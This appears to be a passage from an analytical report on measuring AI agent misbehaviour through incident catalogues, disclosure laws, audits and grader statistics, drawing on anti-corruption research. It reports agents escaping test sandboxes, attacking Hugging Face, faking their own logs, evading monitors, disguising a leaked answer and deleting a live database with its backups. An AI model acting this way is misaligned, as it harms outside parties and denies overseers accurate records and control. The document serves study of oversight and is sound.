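Case counts are much better at proving that something happens. One well-documented case of an agent destroying a live database refutes the claim that agents never do so. Mengesha and colleagues also use databases to set a minimum for harm, reasoning that under-reporting usually far exceeds duplication. That seems reasonable for common harms, but it is risky for very rare ones, because a few duplicates or false allegations could exceed the true number of cases.

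Individual cases also reveal causes that engineers can fix without knowing how often the failure occurs. A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community, along with its database and stored snapshots. Backups give little protection against an agent that can delete them with the access it uses for ordinary work, so a company can require separate access for deleting backups.

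Finally, cases can show what staged tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that an attacker triggers the failure in every test. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, and a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would learn nothing about how its agent behaves in that situation.

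## What AI companies disclose and what the law makes them report

Self-reporting is the most common known way in which foreign bribery comes to light, even though companies have good reasons to keep quiet about the bribes they pay. According to the OECD, it played a role in almost a quarter of the cases that ended in sanctions. The source is unknown for 55 per cent of cases, so self-reporting may account for about half of the cases where the source is known. An earlier OECD study, which International Business Times' *OECD Foreign Bribery Report* summarises, put the share at nearly a third, compared with 13 per cent for local law enforcement, 5 per cent for investigative journalists and 2 per cent for whistleblowers.

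Companies confess partly because prosecutors often treat those that do more leniently. In October 2014 the drilling firm Layne Christensen agreed to pay nearly $5 million over alleged bribes in Africa after reporting itself, as The Christian Science Monitor's *When companies come clean on bribery* recounts. Suppose that a company would pay a fine F if investigators caught it, and that confessing reduces the fine by a share d. If p is its chance of being caught, confessing saves money only when:

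**p × F > (1 − d) × F, or more simply p > 1 − d**

Suppose the fine for bribery is $20 million and confessing halves it, so a company that confesses pays $10 million. A company that puts its chance of being caught at 20 per cent expects to lose only $4 million by staying silent. Confessing would save it money only if it thought it was more likely than not to be caught. Self-reports therefore probably come mostly from companies that already fear exposure. The number of self-reports can also rise because prosecutors offer bigger discounts, even if companies pay no more bribes. The OECD's figures cover only known cases, so they don't show what share of bribe-paying companies confess.

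AI companies rarely face fines for their models' misbehaviour, so leniency gives them little reason to report it, but fear of exposure still can. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, revealed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Once Hugging Face had gone public, staying silent was much riskier for OpenAI than if the incident had affected nobody outside the company.

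### METR's catalogue by source

METR's catalogue of agent incidents depends heavily on voluntary disclosure. Almost half of the 44 incidents it held in June 2026 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's tests and behaviour.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 |
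| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

The chance of an incident being reported differs greatly between companies, so ranking them by published incidents would be misleading. Such a ranking would make Anthropic's models look seven times worse than OpenAI's, and every other company's look perfect. If one company finds 40 incidents and describes 20, and another finds 200 and describes two, the first will have ten times as many entries despite finding a fifth as many incidents. METR doesn't rank companies this way, but a reader who counts the entries could easily do so.

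The same problem affects comparisons between models from one company. Of Anthropic's 21 incidents, 13 involve Mythos Preview, 7 Opus 4.7 and 1 Opus 4.6. METR included every public incident it found that was described in enough detail, so a system card with more anecdotes produces more entries. These counts therefore can't establish whether Mythos Preview misbehaved more than Opus 4.6.

METR left tests designed to provoke misbehaviour out of its catalogue, and it believes that most of the published incidents happened in real use. This makes the catalogue better evidence about deployment than many longer lists. METR also found that no agent in the catalogue had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, an agent that had hidden its misbehaviour well would probably not have appeared in a system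 card. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

A count of zero is particularly hard to interpret. When KQED covered the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta disclosed a similar escape within days. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* is a series on agents' activity on the public internet. In October, a volunteer writing for it described agents based on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past websites' restrictions during benchmark runs, but could not establish that any attempt had succeeded. None of the published incidents in METR's catalogue is attributed to the developers of MiniMax, GLM or Grok.

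### Tens of thousands of episodes

The companies' internal records are much larger than the public ones. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from recent months. In these episodes, models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping test environments, hijacking websites or trying to avoid monitors. Even 20,000 episodes would be about 450 times the number in METR's catalogue.

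The two numbers count different things, though. METR selected well-described acts and left out tests meant to provoke them. Mills's total includes activity similar to red-teaming, and it combines testing with real-world use and successful attempts with failed ones. Researchers would have to separate the episodes by setting before they could estimate rates.

| Setting | Where it belongs | What to divide by |
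|---|---|---|
| Test designed to provoke misbehaviour | Red-team rate | Adversarial test runs |
| Test of ability, such as hacking skill | A separate test rate | Runs of that test |
| Real work inside the company | Deployment rate | Internal sessions |
| Real work by customers | Deployment rate | Customer sessions |

Failed attempts can occur in all four settings. An agent that tries to leave its test environment against instructions has misbehaved even if a firewall stops it, so the attempt belongs in a misbehaviour rate but not in a count of harm. Mills says most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm.

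The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that in the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and 700 of them joined in. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions against its systems. One company could list the attack as a single incident, while another could list each agent or action separately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 review by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, identifies this counting problem as unsolved for AI incidents generally.

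Tens of thousands of episodes could also reflect a low rate of misbehaviour, because companies run so many tests. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more. Misbehaviour in 2 per cent of a million runs, or 0.2 per cent of ten million, would produce 20,000 episodes. Her report is good evidence that outsiders see a small part of what the companies know about, but we can't infer much from it about how often an ordinary user's agent misbehaves.

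### What three laws require

Legal duties could make disclosure depend less on each company's choice. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act defines these incidents the same way but gives companies less time to report them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act has its own category of "serious incidents".

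| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Market surveillance authorities |

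The EU column describes the duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, so the original date is an unreliable guide to a provider's current duties. The Commission has also published a separate reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models.

California's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers four kinds of event. Three require serious harm: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic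 risk". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a catastrophic risk as one that would lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

These conditions exclude nearly all everyday lying by AI systems. For example, an agent that falsely tells a customer it ran some tests has deceived a user rather than its developer. If the user works for the developer, the first condition might be met, but a false test report would seldom increase the risk of a catastrophe.

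The public would learn little even from the incidents that companies report. People can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions that go to legislators and the governor may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The state must also produce an annual summary, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated. The summary therefore won't allow comparisons between companies. Reports under the EU law also go to authorities, not to the public.

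### Whether known episodes would be reportable

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these laws because it was severe and harmed another company. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe.

Whether the deception clause applies is less clear. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls and faked parts of their logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Someone would also have to show that the deception had materially increased a catastrophic risk. New York's law would probably give the same result, because its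 definition is the same. Under the EU's definition, the attack would be reportable only if it had led to one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes the second episode, in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to its task, then widened its margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise. An analysis found that features associated with avoiding suspicion were active inside the model. This is strong evidence of AI misbehaviour, but none of the three laws would require a report. The agent injured nobody and did not raise the risk of a catastrophe, and the EU's definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened.

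California may widen its definition. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials how to include loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations his office published in November, which include more incident reporting but are not law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. It would cover models still in training or testing whose conduct could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would probably include the Hugging Face attack, but an agent that disguised a leaked answer would still go unreported.

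A total of zero in the state's annual summary could also mean either that no incident met the definition or that companies had failed to report those that did. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have an older duty to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and misleading statements can make them legally liable. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared companies' SEC filings with incidents from the three public databases that rely largely on news coverage. They found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event.

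Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For half of the incidents, the companies involved disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in their next filing. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

Coverage was better for events that could cost the company money. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved in its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, but not the type involved in changes to Google's search algorithms that reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

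The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. This may be partly because companies now tend to list every possible AI risk. Earlier research found that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely linked to later breaches after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because they began to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. The study counts a general warning as a match, so its estimate that half of incidents had a match is generous.

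The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also counts fraud and other misuse as incidents. The results are therefore better evidence of how poorly securities filings record AI harm than of how often AI systems misbehave.

### The penalty for candour

Publishing counts of misbehaviour can harm the companies that disclose most. For example, Mills's report includes an Anthropic model's escape rate of 1.5 per cent, in tests that the model could not solve without escaping, because Anthropic had published the figure. If journalists and customers treat such figures as a ranking, a company's lawyers have a good reason to recommend disclosing less in its next system card.

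Some evidence suggests that candour can help a company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. But warning investors that a model might misbehave is much less damaging than publishing how many times it did. The smaller reaction may also just mean that investors had already taken the risk into account.

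People usually argue that a uniform duty to report removes the penalty for disclosing incidents, because no company can then look better by staying silent. California's legislature took this view when it found "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting necessary, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) records. A company that has already admitted a serious incident also has an interest in making its rivals follow the same rule, which may be one reason OpenAI now wants a stronger law.

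A duty to report known incidents removes the advantage of hiding them, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Suppose two companies each handle ten million sessions containing 1,000 acts of misbehaviour. One reviews a random half of its sessions, and the other reviews a random 2 per cent. If both recognise 80 per cent of the acts in the sessions they review, the first finds about 400 and the second about 16. Both could obey the law by reporting everything they found, but the more careful company would look worse because it would report 25 times as many incidents.

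Companies learn about incidents from people as well as from automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38 per cent of all incidents. A company with an easy complaints process could therefore report more incidents than one that ignores its customers.

Secrecy is another way to protect candid companies. California's totals are anonymous, which protects each company's reputation but leaves customers unable to use them to choose between products. The regulator could still compare companies privately if it knew how many sessions each had handled and how thoroughly each had searched them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's reports must include whether an incident involved internal use of a model. That would at least help separate some of the settings that the Axios total mixes.

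Uniform reporting duties are still better than asking companies to publish less, provided the law also sets a minimum search. If each company in the example had to review one million randomly chosen sessions, each would expect to find about 80 acts. The more careful company could then search further without looking worse, as long as people compared only the results of the required search.

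## Audits of random samples

If a law made every company review a million randomly chosen sessions, those reviews would be audits. Suppose auditors draw 10,000 sessions at random from ten million and find misbehaviour in 20. Their best estimate is then that 20,000 of the ten million sessions contain misbehaviour, even if no user complained. Nobody can scale up reports in this way, because the share of cases that people report is unknown. Auditors know how many sessions they examined and don't have to wait for a victim to notice something, but they can still overlook misbehaviour or see it where there is none.

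### How Olken measured the missing money

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether government audits or public meetings would reduce theft from Indonesian village road projects. Olken needed a measure of theft that depended on neither. It came from the engineers who dug up the roads, whose results matched villagers' beliefs so poorly.

Each village's accounts listed the price and quantity of every material and type of labour. Olken's team estimated the same figures independently. To estimate quantities, the engineers measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel in the holes they dug and multiplied the volume per square metre by the road's length and width. For each price, Olken used the median of three to five quotes from people outside the village, including truck drivers and recent buyers. Workers also told the team which tasks the project had paid for, because officials could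 bill the project for voluntary work.

The four test roads showed how much material a village with honest accounts would appear to have lost. The team measured the materials on the trucks, and engineers dug up samples between a week and a year later. For every cubic metre of rock the engineers found, 1.2 had gone into the road. The ratio for gravel was 1.75, apparently because some of it had slipped between the rocks and the engineers had counted it as sand.

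Suppose the engineers find 40 cubic metres of gravel in a village's road. Multiplying by 1.75 gives 70 cubic metres delivered. If the village claims to have bought 90, then 20 are missing. Without the test roads, the figure would have been 50. Olken expressed the gap as a difference of logarithms:

**missing share = ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated actual spending)**

With honest prices, the gravel in this example gives ln(90 ÷ 70), or about 25 per cent.

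The estimated average level of theft depends on these corrections. It fell from 24 to 22 per cent when Olken treated sand and gravel as one material. Comparisons between villages are more reliable, because an error in the ratios affects all villages in much the same way.

The team also had to drop about 12 per cent of the villages. Some, for example, had combined the road with other projects in their accounts, and others had laid asphalt and refused to let anyone break it. Olken found that whether a village was dropped was unrelated to whether it faced an audit, so dropping them should not bias the experiment. It could still bias the average, since people with something to hide have more reason to refuse.

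### What changed when an audit was certain

Before construction began, Olken's team told 283 of the 608 villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The other 325 kept the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent. Nobody in either group knew that engineers would come to dig holes, so the measurement could not have made people more honest.

Missing money averaged 27.7 per cent in the villages with the usual likelihood of an audit and 19.2 per cent in those that expected one. Overall, Olken estimates that expecting an audit reduced missing money by about eight percentage points. His estimates for the road alone ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the statistical adjustments, and the smallest could be due to chance. When he included culverts and other small works, the estimates varied less and were around nine points.

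The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft, because the engineers took their measurements before the final audits. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research network that runs such experiments, describes the audit agency as having a reputation for corruption. Even so, each audit reduced theft by about $468, more than its cost of about $335.

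Wider participation had a much smaller effect. In some villages, chosen by a separate lottery, the team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to each of the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing money fell by only an estimated two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The invitations did help villagers protect their own wages, reducing missing labour costs by 14 to 22 percentage points, but they had no effect on the money missing from materials, which accounted for most of the spending.

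Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. An AI company that chose which users to ask about its agents could get similarly misleading answers.

Audits may also have led officials to replace some theft with favouritism in hiring. The government's auditors did not check who got jobs on the road. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30 per cent for all households. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of favouritism, though officials worried about an audit might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

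AI developers face a similar problem when they penalise whatever their monitors detect. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A fall in the rate of detected misbehaviour could then mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour.

The auditors' own reports would have been a poor measure of theft. The auditors found a problem in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt. Few if any findings could have supported a prosecution. Villages with better administrative scores did have less money missing, so the scores gave some information about theft. But treating 90 per cent as the share of corrupt villages would confuse suspicion with proof, as would treating a grader's flags as a count of misbehaviour.

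### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to choose municipalities by public lottery and send auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan counted the irregularities in the audit reports, such as rigged tenders and inflated invoices. The lottery excluded the largest cities, but neither politics nor suspicion influenced the choice among the rest, so the average count in the audited municipalities is a fair estimate of the average across all eligible ones.

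Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who could not. Conviction counts could not have established this, since prosecutors might treat a mayor with a political future differently from one about to leave office. Their earlier paper, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), also used the lottery, comparing municipalities whose audit results came out before the 2004 elections with those audited afterwards. Voters punished mayors whose audits had revealed corruption, especially where a local radio station could spread the news.

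Some municipalities were drawn in the lottery more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan, could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Past audits reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely.

That is much smaller than the effect in Indonesia, where missing money fell by eight or nine percentage points, or about 30 per cent. But the Indonesian villages knew that an audit was coming, whereas a Brazilian municipality that had already been audited faced only a small chance of another audit. Companies that expect someone to examine their logs every year may therefore respond more than companies that have been investigated once.

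### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Under the ordinary system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent teams measured the same kind of emissions and found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it.

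The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the plant's control over payment.

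AI companies have even more control than the plants did. They hold the logs, usually use their own models to read them, and decide what to publish. This doesn't prove that they distort their results, and Anthropic replaced its first, milder account of its models' break-ins with a harsher one. But the Gujarat plants' official figures also looked credible until someone else measured.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic review

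*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents. An OpenAI model reads the sessions after they end, including the agent's reasoning, and refers suspicious ones to people. Anthropic has published the results of two searches for break-ins by its models. It has also studied ordinary conversations, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe in *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

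| Review | What it covers | Who reads it | Random sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding monitor | Almost all coding-agent sessions by employees | An OpenAI model, then people for flagged sessions | No, close to a full count |
| Anthropic's first search | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests | AI agents | No, selected for possible internet access |
| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources | An automated scan, then Claude for 9.2 million | No, a search for signs of internet access |
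| Anthropic's conversation study | 1.5 million consumer chats from one week | Two Claude models | Yes |

Reviewing almost every session nearly eliminates sampling error, but it doesn't show what the reviewer misses. If people check only the sessions that OpenAI's monitor flags, they can count its false alarms but not the misbehaviour it fails to flag. The monitor also covers only employees' ordinary coding sessions. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability, so even a perfect count from those sessions would not have included it.

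Anthropic had a similar gap. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored its internal coding agents and some high-risk tests, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, automatically and after the tests had finished. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. In cybersecurity tests, it now also uses a classifier that can stop a run before the model acts.

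### Four incidents and two denominators

Anthropic's two searches found four incidents, which involved seven test runs.

| Model | What it did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | 4 |
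| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | 1 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's information | 1 |

The last of these happened in January 2026, before the other three came to light. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. Anthropic noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR, that its first search had skipped the transcripts containing this run.

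The first search therefore failed because its coverage was incomplete. A better grader would not have helped, because it could not have found misconduct in transcripts missing from the sampling frame, the list from which auditors select cases.

The incidents also don't give a useful rate. Six of the seven runs were among the first 141,000 transcripts, or about 4 per 100,000. Dividing all seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1 in 69 million. The first rate is almost 3,000 times the second because the wider search included a great many transcripts in which a break-in was never possible. Anthropic would need to divide by the number of cybersecurity runs that actually had open internet access.

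A random sample would have been a bad way to find these incidents. If Anthropic had read a random 1 per cent of the 481 million transcripts, it would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the seven runs. Targeted searches are better for finding rare disasters, while random samples are better for estimating how often common misbehaviour occurs.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. It found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious, the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Another set of classifiers would have blocked two of the three. Three cases are far too few to measure accuracy, since catching two is consistent with a true detection rate from about 9 to 99 per cent.

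Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, reviewers dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### A random sample of conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study is closer to a real audit. They took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

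To protect privacy, they used a method from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), in which models read and summarise the conversations so that people need not see the originals. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

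The most common severe problem was reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusion about a government plot or supplying fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In 0.048 per cent, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one.

Only part of what the study counts is AI misbehaviour. Confirming a delusion probably breaks the developer's rules. But the study also counts people who hand all their moral decisions to the model, which may be bad for them even if the model follows every instruction.

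The study can still detect harm that a company relying on complaints would mostly miss, because people often like being told they are right. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of approving ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues found in the same kind of user feedback that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the December rate, because the mix of users who give feedback may have changed. Repeating the random sample every few months would avoid this problem.

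The rates also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. A shift in use towards software would therefore lower the overall rate even if the model did not change.

### How many sessions an audit needs

An audit that finds nothing can still set an upper limit on the true rate. If misbehaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a simple approximation:

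**95% upper limit after zero cases ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If auditors review 3,000 randomly sampled sessions and find no misbehaviour, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in ten million, they would have to review 30 million sessions without finding a case. These figures assume that the grader recognises every case. If it catches only 60 per cent, the upper limit after 3,000 sessions with no detected cases rises to about 1 in 600.

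The rule also treats sessions as independent, but agents can act together, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face. A sample from that week could contain many related acts, while one from the week before could contain none, so auditors should spread their sample over time.

Auditors can save effort by oversampling risky work. Suppose long agent sessions make up 2 per cent of traffic and go wrong 1 time in 200. A simple random sample of 10,000 sessions would include about 200 long ones, and on average one of those would have gone wrong. If auditors drew 5,000 of the 10,000 from the long sessions, they would expect to find 25 cases. They would then multiply the rate they found by 0.02, the long sessions' share of traffic, to get those sessions' contribution to the overall rate.

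### When most alarms are false

Once a company can review millions of sessions, the grader's mistakes matter more than the size of the sample. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of innocent sessions that it correctly leaves alone. Some flags come from real cases and others from innocent sessions:

**flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

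Rearranging this gives the true rate:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose 35 in every 100,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, and the grader catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent sessions.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With misbehaviour | 35 | 31.5 |
| Innocent | 99,965 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **131.5** |

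About three-quarters of the flags are false, although the grader correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent sessions. A company that published the flagged share would overstate the rate almost fourfold. The formula gives the true rate: (0.001315 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00035, or 35 in 100,000.

But the correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. With the same number of flags, an assumed specificity of 99.95 per cent would give a rate of 91 in 100,000, and 99.87 per cent would give about 2. Checking 10,000 innocent sessions by hand would not show which figure is right. Ten false alarms, for example, would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

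It is easier to have people read all 131 or so flagged sessions and remove the false alarms. Researchers then need to estimate how many cases the grader missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions helps little when misses are this rare, since finding none in 3,000 sessions would only give an upper bound of about 100 per 100,000. Researchers can also insert transcripts of known misbehaviour and count how many the grader catches, though this measures its sensitivity only to the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to include.

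False positives could also inflate Sharma and colleagues' figure for severe reality distortion. If their two models together wrongly rated 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 cases would be false. Their published checks don't rule this out. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one step of a human's, but a moderate case rated severe would pass that test. The screening model also missed slightly more than 10 per cent of the relevant conversations, but that error would make the figure too low.

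The confidence intervals do not account for grading errors. The interval for actual reality distortion is narrow, from 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, because the sample was large. It describes how much the estimate might change if the same graders assessed another random sample. Using different graders could change the estimate much more.

### What outsiders found without the logs

People outside AI companies can sometimes find traces that agents leave on public websites. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026) analyses records from a web security service. The analysis, published for Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents between November 2025 and September 2026.

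The stronger evidence begins on 6 March, at least two months before the agent incidents already public. On three occasions, agents also tried to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Kovacs (2026) adds in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed non-public government information.

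A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) reported two more failed attempts, against websites of the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives. This time the researchers also used records from a Portuguese web archive. They said they had so far found no case in these records of agents reaching information that was not already public.

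The researchers can use the 30,000 scans to show that something happened and when, but not to count misbehaviour or calculate its rate. Some scans may have come from people or ordinary software, one agent can make many scans, and most scans were not attempts to hack anything. The researchers also don't know how many agent sessions never touched these two services.

Outsiders often can't identify the agent. In October, Transluce published a volunteer's report of possible agents searching historical newspaper archives, but the model and its operator were unknown. OpenAI or Anthropic could check such a pattern against its own logs, which outsiders can't do. The outside records are still valuable because no AI company chose what went into them. If a company reported that its agents had done nothing unusual before May, the activity from March would be a reason to ask how the company had searched.

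### What an audit of the logs misses

Company audits often leave out some customers. Sharma and colleagues studied a consumer service, so they did not cover businesses that build Claude into their own products. OpenAI's monitor covers employees. Suppose an audit covers 70 per cent of sessions and finds misbehaviour in 35 per 100,000 of them. If the rate among the excluded customers were ten times as high, the overall rate would be about 130 per 100,000, almost four times the audit's figure, even if the audit itself made no errors.

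Harm can also happen after a conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues could tell that a user had acted on a false belief only if the user said so in the conversation, so they regard their figures for actual harm as probably minimums. Similarly, a log may show that an agent deleted a file but not that someone needed the file the next morning.

Logs may also be wrong. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents were also unreliable. Auditors can guard against altered logs by comparing them with records that the agent can't change, such as logs kept on a separate server.

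Outsiders rarely get to make such checks. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for that investigation. METR says they focused mostly on the week of 7 to 13 July, not on the earlier incidents during training. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Both investigations cover known incidents, so neither measures how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

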